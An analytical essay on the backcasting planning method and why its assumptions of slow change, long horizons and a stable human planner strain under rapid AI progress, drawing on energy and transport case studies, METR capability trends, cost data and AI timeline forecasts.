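# Why backcasting's assumptions of slow change and a stable planner strain under transformative AI

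## How backcasting works and what it takes for granted

Backcasting is a planning method in which a planner describes a desirable future, called the end state, and sets a date for it. The planner is the person, government, company or coalition that sets the goal and expects to steer towards it. The planner works back from the chosen date to the present to identify the ordered steps that lead to the end state, called the pathway, and when each step would have to happen. The time between today and the chosen date is the planning horizon. Energy analysts devised the method in the 1970s and early 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to transport, water, food, cities and household consumption. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, counted 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with "backcasting" in their title, abstract or keywords.

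Most backcasting work deals with systems that change slowly, such as power grids, road networks and housing. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might make these systems change faster. It might also change who plans and acts, particularly through AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. How much this would weaken backcasting depends on the method's assumptions, only some of which its founders wrote down.

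### From soft energy paths to a general method

*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) traces the idea of backcasting, which is older than the word, to what planners in the 1960s called normative forecasting. Erich Jantsch argued in 1967 that planners should set goals for technology and then work towards them, as the Apollo space programme did. But backcasting got its form from an essay on American energy policy.

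*Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two paths that the United States might follow over the next 50 years. The "hard" path continued existing policy, with more coal, more oil and gas from offshore and the Arctic, and between 450 and 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. The "soft" path combined efficient use of energy with renewable sources, and used fossil fuels sparingly as a bridge. The country then used about 75 quadrillion British thermal units a year, and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170. Lovins sketched a soft path in which consumption reached only about 95 in 2000 and then fell gradually, with soft technologies meeting virtually all energy needs by 2025.

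The two curves came from different procedures. Official forecasters extended the trend in demand and then looked for enough fuel to meet it. Lovins's soft path "works backward from a strategic goal" to determine what the country must do and when. Lovins argued that someone who plans one power station at a time will never see such a path, and that each large investment in the hard path puts the soft one further out of reach. He thought the general direction had to be settled soon, but nobody needed to commit to the particulars of the 2025 energy economy before the end of the century.

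That date has now passed. *The Road Not Yet Taken*, a 2026 anniversary essay from RMI, the energy institute Lovins co-founded, reports that solar panel costs have fallen 99.9% since 1976, yet it still presents the soft path as a choice ahead. RMI is hardly a neutral judge of Lovins's work, but even on a sympathetic reading, the country did not take the pathway in his backcast, although the technology improved enormously.

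The Canadian researcher John Robinson named backcasting and gave it a procedure. *Energy backcasting* (1982) presented Lovins's approach as a general way of analysing policy, in which the analyst sets goals and then determines how to meet them. According to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), Robinson turned Lovins's principles into six steps. The steps centred on a model of the economy in the final year, from which the analyst derived a matching scenario of energy demand. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended the method from energy to environment and development problems in general, and proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years.

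According to Quist, Robinson always held that backcasts are meant to indicate the relative feasibility of different futures and their social, environmental and political implications, not to serve as blueprints. An analyst can therefore backcast from a future that nobody has decided to pursue, or from an undesirable one to learn how to avoid it.

From the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada brought citizens, companies and interest groups into backcasting. The term now covers a range of methods, and Kishita and colleagues say it is not well defined or standardised. Later writers have also developed versions with revision built in. It makes sense to examine the classic form first, because the variants mostly keep its basic structure.

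### How it differs from forecasting

Futures researchers often sort scenarios by the question they are used to answer. Predictive scenarios are used to answer "what will happen?", explorative ones "what can happen?", and normative ones "how can a specific target be reached?" Forecasting is predictive, while backcasting is normative and is about, in Robinson's words, "how desirable futures can be attained".

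Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, draw on a 1996 paper by the Swedish futures researcher Karl Henrik Dreborg to contrast forecasting with backcasting. A forecaster takes initial conditions and a causal model and computes where the system will go. Dominant trends determine which issues get attention, and policymakers adapt to those trends at the margin. A backcaster starts from a problem that society needs to solve and treats human intentions as causes in their own right, which a causal model cannot completely predict. Backcasters therefore use mathematical models much less often and rely more on expert judgement.

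Backcasters routinely make forecasts too. When Damsø and colleagues planned a fully renewable energy supply for the Danish Region of Zealand in 2050, they first projected that the region's energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050 if nobody intervened. They then estimated that efficiency and savings could bring the 2050 figure down to 75 petajoules, and that the region would have about 129 petajoules of renewable resources. The end state was a choice, but whether it looked attainable depended on a 42-year projection. Höjer and Mattsson, two Swedish researchers whom Quist discusses, regard forecasting and backcasting as complements, and would begin with a forecast to check whether present trends miss the target.

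### The steps

Geurs and van Wee set out the procedure in seven steps, adapted from Robinson's 1990 paper. They offer it as a general outline, not a formal method.

1. Determine the objectives. The analyst states the purpose of the study, settles its period, area and subject, and decides how many scenarios to build.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. Wherever possible a goal becomes a number, so that there is something to measure the scenario against.
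3. Describe the present system, including the forces that drive it.
4. Specify the outside conditions, which Robinson calls "exogenous variables". These are things the analyst takes as given and does not choose, such as economic growth, population, incomes, fuel prices and international relations.
5. Carry out the scenario analysis. The analyst works out what the system looks like at the end point and at points on the way, and reworks the picture until its parts are consistent.
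6. Determine what implementation requires. This covers the changes in behaviour and institutions that the scenario needs, and the policies that could bring them about.
7. Analyse the impacts. The analyst estimates the social, economic and environmental effects, compares the outcome with the targets from step 2, and returns to steps 2, 4 and 5 if the two do not fit.

The return loop in step 7 matters more than its place at the end suggests. A scenario may meet its emission target but wreck the economy or need more land than the country has. The analyst then has to loosen the target, change the scenario or revisit the outside conditions. Analysts usually repeat this loop several times before finishing a backcast, so the method involves more than fixing a goal and working backwards from it.

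Geurs and van Wee point out that Robinson's outline, like most backcasts before theirs, pays little attention to when events happen between the base year and the target year. They consider timing essential, because a measure that takes 20 years to work is useless if it starts 10 years before the target year. Their study therefore adds a dated timetable.

### When the method fits

Dreborg's 1996 paper also set out the kinds of problem for which backcasting is useful. The health workshop paper *A healthy turn in urban climate change policies* reproduces the list, which has five entries:

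- The problem is complex and affects many sectors and levels of society.
- It calls for major change, because marginal adjustments within the existing order will not be enough.
- Dominant trends, which forecasters usually build on, are part of the problem.
- Much of the problem consists of externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction and that markets handle badly.
- "The time horizon is long enough to allow considerable scope for deliberate choice."

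The first four conditions describe the problem, and climate change easily meets all of them. The condition on the time horizon concerns the planner's freedom. Existing equipment, contracts and laws settle most of what will happen in the near term, but they eventually wear out or expire, and decisions made today can then have an effect. Dreborg held that people have relatively large power to steer development in the long run, and that their own sense of what is possible or reasonable may be the greater obstacle. A distant date also helps with that obstacle. The organisers of the health workshop set the future 20 or 50 years away partly so that participants could think beyond current practical limits and routines.

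A long horizon gives both time to act and room to imagine, but the two need not go together. A group can imagine freely about next year without being able to change much of it.

Dreborg's criterion does not specify a number of years, but other writers do. *Transitioning to a high renewable net-zero power generation system in Malaysia* gives 20 to 25 years as usual, for Dreborg's reason, and Kishita and colleagues mention 40 to 50 years for energy systems whose supply infrastructure has to be replaced. These figures are best read as estimates of how long particular systems take to respond. A shorter horizon might meet the criterion in a system that responded faster, and a 30-year horizon would fail it if events settled the outcome in the first three years.

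### A worked example: Dutch transport to 2030

Geurs and van Wee report on the Dutch part of a project on environmentally sustainable transport run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their study is a good example of backcasting because every step includes numbers.

The project began with environmental limits. Pollution typically exceeded critical levels by a factor of two to five, which implied improvements of 50% to 90%. The OECD derived its targets from this: by 2030, transport in member countries should emit 80% less carbon dioxide (CO2) than in 1990, and 90% less nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. The Dutch researchers added a 90% cut in fine particles, along with limits on noise and land use. The project did not consider costs at this stage. Its CO2 target contrasts with the 6% cut under the Kyoto Protocol, which was a compromise between environmental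 and economic aims.

The business-as-usual scenario for the present system and outside conditions assumed economic growth of 2% to 2.5% a year, population growth of 14% between 1990 and 2030, and constant attitudes and travel behaviour for a population of given size and composition. The end state, by contrast, assumes that people live and travel very differently.

In the baseline, transport CO2 in 2030 is 159, with 1990 set at 100. (The running text has a rise of "more than 30%", but the later comparisons use 159.) The target is 20, so the scenario has to remove about 87% of the emissions that would otherwise occur in 2030, which is harder than the headline 80% suggests.

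The researchers closed the gap by trial and error, using expert judgement, the literature and some model runs. Each country team built one scenario from technology alone, one from changes in mobility alone, and one that combined them, and the paper reports the combined one. In that scenario, cars are small hybrids, about 80% more fuel-efficient than the new cars of the time. New Dutch cars had become about 25% more fuel-efficient between 1980 and 2000. Car use is half its business-as-usual level, and air travel is a quarter of its business-as-usual level. Road haulage's share of freight transport drops from about 60% to 25%, and food travels 40% less far. Technology and changed behaviour each account for about half of the CO2 reduction.

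The main policy instrument is a system of tradable CO2 permits. Every resident receives a free yearly budget, at first enough to drive about 8,000 kilometres in an efficient hybrid or 1,400 in a conventional car. Residents may buy or sell permits. Fuel taxes and road pricing apply until the permit system replaces them after 2015. The government announces the shrinking budgets in advance so that people can prepare. The plan also includes land-use policy, cycle routes, freight terminals, lower speed limits and bans on combustion engines in city centres.

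For the timetable they assumed that each instrument has its full effect by 2030 and counted backwards. Their lead times come partly from history. Earlier technical measures against emissions in the Netherlands had needed about 6 years on average for acceptance and adjustment, and a further 18 for implementation, so a typical measure aimed at 2030 would have had to enter the political debate by 2006. For the transport package they assumed about 5 years of preparation, fewer for easy instruments and more for difficult ones like the permits. Subtracting their figures from 2030 gives the latest starting dates in the right-hand column:

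| Kind of measure | Preparation | Implementation and full effect | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and information | about 5 years | 1 to 5 years | 2020 to 2024 |
| New technology in road vehicles | about 5 years | up to 15 years | 2010 |
| Land use and infrastructure | about 5 years | 15 to 20 years | 2005 to 2010 |

In the 2004 paper, the measures that sound least urgent, such as deciding where to put houses and freight terminals, are the ones to begin at once, while a regulation could wait for well over a decade. Planners who worked forward from the present and took the easy measures first could miss this order, which is perhaps the study's best argument for backcasting.

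The same subtraction shows that a 2030 target can leave too little time. Geurs and van Wee allowed at least 15 to 30 years to renew the stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. If renewal takes 30 years and preparation takes 5, work would have had to start in 1995, before the study began. They gave fuel cells only a "modest" share of shipping, half the market, so that owners would not have to scrap fairly new ships. They also said their analysis would hold for a later target year, such as 2040 or 2050, but not for one substantially earlier than 2030, because measures and policies would not have time to work.

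In the last step, they estimated the economic cost. Gross domestic product in 2030 is 4% to 8% below business as usual, which is equivalent to growth being 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year slower, and employment is 1% to 3% lower. Transport's share of the economy falls from 9% to 3%. They thought their simple method probably overstated the losses.

The authors showed that the end state was attainable on paper, but they did not expect it to happen. Cuts of this size within three decades did "not seem realistic" to them in the political, economic and social context of the time. They saw a chance of timely action only if public awareness changed radically, for example after climate disasters. They also echoed Robinson's caution, presenting the package and timetable as an illustration of one plausible path, not a blueprint.

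### What the example takes for granted

Backcasting's most explicit assumption is a horizon of decades. Robinson gives a range of years, and Dreborg makes a sufficiently long horizon a condition for using the method. In the Dutch study, the horizon follows from the lead times. According to the study, a planner who had to reach the same end state in five years could use only information campaigns and the quickest regulations, which could not achieve an 80% cut.

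Backcasting's long horizon rests on slow stock turnover, the gradual rate at which owners retire and replace long-lived equipment, buildings and networks. Lovins relied on it when he let energy demand decline as inefficient buildings, machines and cars "are slowly modified or replaced". Geurs and van Wee gave figures for it in years. It does not appear among Robinson's steps or Dreborg's conditions, presumably because it is a fact about energy and transport and not a rule of method. Slow turnover is usually, and rightly, described as an obstacle, but it also makes a timetable possible. Someone who knows that a car fleet takes 15 years to renew can say in 2004 what has to be on sale in 2015. If nobody can estimate the useful life of equipment or software, planners cannot work out such dates by counting back from the target.

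Robinson gives outside conditions a step of their own but mostly leaves unsaid the assumption that they will stay outside conditions, unaffected by the pathway or by surprises. Step 7 offers some protection, since the analyst can go back and change them. In the Dutch case the pathway did affect growth, but by at most 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to undermine the analysis. However, these revisions happen while the analyst is still at work, and none of the seven steps provides for an outside condition that shifts ten years into the pathway.

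Electricity planning already offers a small example of the difficulty. According to RMI, forecasts of demand from AI data centres have begun to influence what utilities build, reviving interest in gas-fired plants and slowing the retirement of coal. RMI objects that the forecasts treat this demand as fixed, when efficiency, storage and flexible scheduling can reshape it. If RMI is right, planners who list the demand as an outside condition are giving up a choice they could make.

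Early writers on backcasting assumed that people are the only actors and had no reason to say so. Dreborg writes of the power of "man" to influence development. According to Quist, Dreborg wanted backcasts to reach political parties, public authorities, municipalities, enterprises and an informed public. The Dutch permits work because travellers notice a budget and adjust their trips to it. In the study, people develop, buy and use technology, but technology never makes a decision, so step 6 needs to cover only the behaviour of people and institutions.

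Backcasting also implies a planner who persists, though its founders' statements conflict on this point. Quist notes that early energy backcasts usually took the viewpoint of a government, and the Dutch timetable needs a government that keeps to its plan for about 25 years. That government would introduce fuel taxes, replace them with permits after 2015 and tighten the permits until 2030, through several elections. None of the seven steps covers a change of planner, and critics have since complained that backcasts leave out who is supposed to act. Robinson, however, insists that backcasts are not blueprints. If the purpose is to compare futures, no planner has to stay in power until the end state, and a new government can use the comparison as well as the old one could. Some studies never had a planner with the power to carry out their plans. Damsø and colleagues acknowledge that the Region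 of Zealand has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to enact the plan.

Some uses of a backcast therefore depend on the assumption more than others. A ministry can use the Dutch study to learn whether technology alone could meet the target (very unlikely) without relying on the timetable. But if it starts moving housing and freight terminals in 2005, expecting its successors to introduce permits after 2015, it depends on those successors for most of the result.

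## Planning horizons when AI capabilities change within months

A distant end date frees the planner from present constraints. It also affects how far apart the pathway's milestones and reviews are, since planners space them by how quickly they expect the system to change. On Robinson's scale of 20 to 100 years, a review every five years is frequent. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, submit new national targets every five years.

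The Dutch transport study shows why such gaps were reasonable. It assumed economic growth of 2% to 2.5% a year, which makes an economy 10% to 13% larger after five years. Planners returning after five years would have found the country slightly richer but otherwise much the same. Some common measures of AI capability grow by about 10% to 13% in a month.

### How much changes between two reviews

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it doubles 12*t*/*d* times in *t* years and grows by a factor of 2^(12*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of six months and reviews five years apart, it doubles ten times between reviews and grows by a factor of 1,024. The table shows the growth for other doubling times and intervals between reviews.

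| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 380 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 32,768 times |

By the same formula, a planner who wants to keep the change between reviews to a factor of *k* has to review the plan every *d* × log₂*k* months. For a quantity that doubles every six months, keeping the change to the Dutch economy's 13% would take a review about once a month. Few planners need to review that often, because much of the growth will not alter any decision. But a planner who keeps the five-year gap is assuming that a thousandfold change will not alter any decision either, which is much harder to believe.

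These figures illustrate exponential growth and are not a forecast. They are also sensitive to the doubling time, since shortening it from seven months to four multiplies the five-year growth by 86.

### Task length

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

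METR originally estimated that models' time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, which enlarged its set of tasks, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. METR revised the measure again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. It adds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the write-up of the November revision, also conclude that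 these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The estimated doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% error in the doubling time is small for most purposes but matters over five years, when a doubling time of 4.4 months gives growth of about 13,000 times and one of 3.6 months gives about 104,000.

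### Cost

The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen just as quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes work at the research group Epoch AI that tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

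A price that fell 13-fold a year would fall about 370,000-fold in five years, but Roodman and Bye's own data are evidence against extrapolating that way. The price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year.

How far costs will fall also depends on what the planner intends to buy. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from more than 21,000 posted model prices and found that prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models use more text to work through a problem, and that use grew faster than the price per unit of text fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual declines ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold. A planner who will need next year what the best model can do today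 can probably count on a steep fall in cost, but one who plans to keep buying the best model available should not count on any.

### Why nobody can simply extend the curves

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, can complete tasks that take a human expert roughly 12 hours about half the time, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If that task length doubled every six months, in five years it would reach 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's full-time work. If it doubled every four months, it would reach nearly 200 years of such work. METR does not count work that people could trivially split among a team, so it is hard to say what a 200-year task would be, and nobody could time a human expert doing it. In May 2026, METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

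Equal steps on the scale may also be unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, and that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If Lewis is right, "a thousand times as capable" has no clear meaning, and the table above describes only growth in a measurement.

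The rate of progress can change too. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that had driven recent gains. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress sped up at one leading developer, though METR is uncertain why. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

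The trends are good evidence that five years between reviews is too long for any part of a plan that depends on AI capability, since this holds for every doubling time in the table. Planners can learn little from them about what AI systems will be able to do in 2031.

### The forecasts and their record

Forecasters who combine such trends with other evidence disagree by more than a decade. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.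 The researcher Ege Erdil, who took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The 2027 and 2040 dates differ partly because they refer to different events, and automating AI research is a smaller task than automating all work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. That forecast is more comparable to the AI Futures Project's second estimate, and the two differ by a factor of two or three. A 20-year backcast that starts now ends in 2046, six years after Erdil's median. Even on the slower view, then, full automation will more likely than not occur within the backcast's horizon, and the forecasters mainly disagree about how early in the pathway it comes.

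How far should a planner trust any of these dates? Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *Why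 would you ruin your career?*

Todd's examples come mostly from benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, where progress was unusually fast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now. This matters for a backcast because its outside conditions usually include economic growth and employment.

Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own group's scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

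The forecasts' instability may be a bigger problem for a planner than their bias. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By November the group had revised its forecasts again, after an estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. Cotra had a similar experience with a January 2026 forecast. A planner could correct for a steady bias by bringing every date forward, but can't correct in this way for a central estimate that can move 18 months in a quarter.

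### A century in a decade

Forecasts about AI models leave open how fast everything else will change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They start from the premise that technological progress depends on research effort, much of which is thinking. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to continue even after AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers. Total research effort would then grow at roughly AI's rate, and technology would advance much faster. The argument does not require AI systems to improve themselves in a runaway loop, although that would strengthen it.

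If research effort grew by 4% a year over the past century, it grew roughly 50-fold in all. To fit the same increase into ten years, it would have to grow by about 48% a year. At 500 times the 4% rate, AI labour would grow by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold, and would increase 50-fold in under 16 months. AI labour could therefore grow far more slowly than it does now and still fit a century's growth in research effort into ten years.

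New ideas do get harder to find as the easy ones run out, a common objection that this margin helps to answer. The 50-fold increase already partly allows for this difficulty, because it reflects the effort that the last century's discoveries took while ideas were getting harder to find.

The objection from bottlenecks is stronger. Over the past century, laboratories, instruments and factories multiplied along with researchers, so a 50-fold increase in thinking alone would probably achieve less than that combined growth did. More thinking can only partly shorten experiments, construction and approval procedures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will likely have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, though it also expects strong incentives to get past the bottlenecks. Some doubt also remains about whether AI output counts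 as research effort at all. A million unhelpful evaluation designs are worth no more to METR than the handful its staff rejected, so the quantity of AI labour is a poor measure of research effort where judgement is the scarce input.

The argument is therefore much more convincing for software and mathematics than for medicine or transport, and a century of progress in everything at once looks unlikely within ten years. A narrower claim, about AI progress alone, has more support. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of AI progress into months. Uneven compression may be harder for a backcast to handle than even compression, because it changes the order of the steps as well as their timing. If everything sped up tenfold, a planner could keep the order and divide every interval in the timetable by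 ten.

### Overtaken, or described in the wrong terms

Fast change can spoil a desired end state if a capability arrives before the measures meant to accompany it are ready. For example, a planner who read the 2024 survey of AI researchers might have prepared for AI to solve famous open problems in 2054, and left new rules for checking and crediting proofs until the 2040s. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. Backcasters find the latest start date for each measure by counting back from the target date, so when an event comes 28 years early, every latest start date also moves 28 years earlier, and most of them land in the past.

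An end state can also become obsolete long before its date if the terms that describe it stop fitting the world. Energy plans rarely have this problem. Lovins described the American economy of 2025 in British thermal units, and anyone can still compare his figure with actual consumption. By contrast, METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025 and warned 14 months later that it no longer worked well for the strongest models. The AI Futures Project had used time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group explains that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to that point, or whether any finite one would. It now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

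The same can happen to descriptions of society. Suppose a government's end state for 2040 is that every research laboratory employs twice as many scientists, each with an AI assistant. If laboratories come to prefer AI systems to human scientists, the staffing target will no longer be relevant, and changing its date won't fix that.

A plan that has been overtaken by events is easier to notice and repair than one whose description of the end state no longer fits. When an event happens earlier than planned, someone sees it, and the planner brings the remaining dates forward or ties the steps to capability milestones instead. A description that no longer fits may go unnoticed for years, because officials can keep counting scientists and assistants long after those numbers have stopped mattering. The planner then has to describe the end state again, since changing the dates will not fix it.

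Goals stated in more general terms last longer. *Backcasting* (Holmberg and Robert, 2000) recommends starting from a set of non-overlapping principles general enough to help coordinate different sectors of society. A principle such as "people can correct the systems they depend on" would survive several generations of technology. But it has no lead time, so a planner cannot count back from it until someone turns it into a more specific goal, which may go out of date too.

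### Measuring the horizon by choices

A defender of backcasting could reply that Dreborg's condition concerns scope for choice and doesn't specify a number of years, and that this scope takes decades to develop only where equipment lasts for decades. A company that replaces its AI models several times a year may be able to change course more often in three years than a transport ministry can in 30. On this view, three years would be a long horizon for the company, and backcasting would still apply.

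This seems a correct reading of Dreborg, and it may be all some planners need. But whether it works depends on how quickly the planner can respond, as well as on how quickly the system changes. The Dutch researchers allowed about five years to prepare a typical measure, out of a period that ran to 2030. If 30 years of change happen in three, the preparation alone takes longer than the whole horizon. A software company can perhaps prepare ten times faster, but a parliament probably cannot, so the company may have plenty of choices in those three years while the legislature that regulates it has almost none.

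A horizon measured in choices is also harder to know in advance. A transport planner can use the lifespan of cars to estimate roughly when today's decisions will stop limiting later choices. A planner who wants to act before AI takes over most AI research has about a year according to the AI Futures Project's forecast, and may have more than a decade according to Erdil's. With one year, the planner can use only measures that are already prepared, while more than a decade leaves time to pass laws and train people. The planner used to choose the date of the horizon, but now has to estimate it from forecasts that have moved by more than a year within a few months.

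The horizon would also vary within a single plan. Someone planning both an AI service and the power station that supplies it would need a horizon of months for the service and decades for the station.

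## Infrastructure and institutions that still change slowly

The decades-long horizon for a power station depends on equipment being replaced slowly. But slow replacement keeps old equipment in the majority only if the total amount of equipment also grows slowly, an assumption that energy and transport planners seldom had to examine.

### When old equipment stops dominating

Suppose every item in a stock lasts *L* years and the items' ages are evenly spread. After *T* years, owners have retired a share *T*/*L* of the old stock, so 1 − *T*/*L* remains. If the total stock has grown by a factor of *G*, the old items make up (1 − *T*/*L*)/*G* of the whole. The table shows the old items' share after three years for equipment that lasts 25 years.

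| Growth of the total stock | *G* after 3 years | Share of old items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 88% |
| 4.3% a year | 1.13 | 78% |
| Doubles every 4 years | 1.68 | 52% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2.83 | 31% |
| Doubles every year | 8 | 11% |

The equipment's lifetime hardly affects the last row. The share would be 9% if the equipment lasted 10 years and 12% if it lasted 50. When the total grows that fast, the share depends far more on how quickly builders can add new equipment than on how quickly the old equipment wears out.

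To keep a stock at a constant size, builders replace 12% of it in three years. To double it every year, they would have to add about seven times the original stock over the same period, or 59 times their normal output.

The formula also gives only shares, while many end states are about amounts. Suppose a country gets all its electricity from coal and its government wants 90% to be clean. If the country doubles its capacity every year and builds only clean plants, it almost reaches the target in three years without closing any coal plants early, and how long those plants last hardly matters. But if the government wants to cut emissions by 80%, as the Dutch researchers did for transport, this growth doesn't help, because the 88% of coal plants still standing can go on emitting as before.

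Infrastructure lifetimes could change too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argued in an interview with Forethought that it makes sense for a fast-growing economy to build cheap, disposable infrastructure. This is presumably because the steel and labour used to make a building last longer could instead go into more machines, whose output would soon pay for a replacement. A planner who expects a new data centre to last 25 years could therefore be wrong about *L* as well as *G*.

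### How long construction takes

Lead times in 2025 were far too long for a yearly doubling. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the time to build at two to three years for a data centre and four to eight for a transmission line in an advanced economy. The agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. S&P Global reported in May 2025 that the wait for some gas turbines had reached seven years. Chip factories are quicker to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that American ones in the 2010s took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production.

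Connecting a power plant to the grid can take longer than building it. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024), the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, up from three years in 2015 and less than two in 2008.

AI would affect these delays in different ways. Much of the wait for an electrical transformer is time spent behind earlier orders, which manufacturers could shorten by opening more factories. Construction takes time, but companies can build at many sites at once, so it delays growth without capping it. Requests to connect to a grid all go through that grid's operator, so more requests make the queue longer.

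Some companies have found ways around the queue. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to install 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis. It ran gas turbines on the site to supplement the grid. The two to three years given for data centres is therefore not a physical minimum. But xAI was supplying only itself, and a city can't supply its hospitals and homes that way.

The stock model does not describe institutions well. New power stations reduce the old ones' share of the total, but a new agency does not make an old one less important if the old one still has to sign every permit. The permit office becomes more important if the number of projects grows eightfold while the office stays the same size.

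### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI's effects will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products. AI has its effects when people use it, and they argue that each stage leading to that use has its own speed limit.

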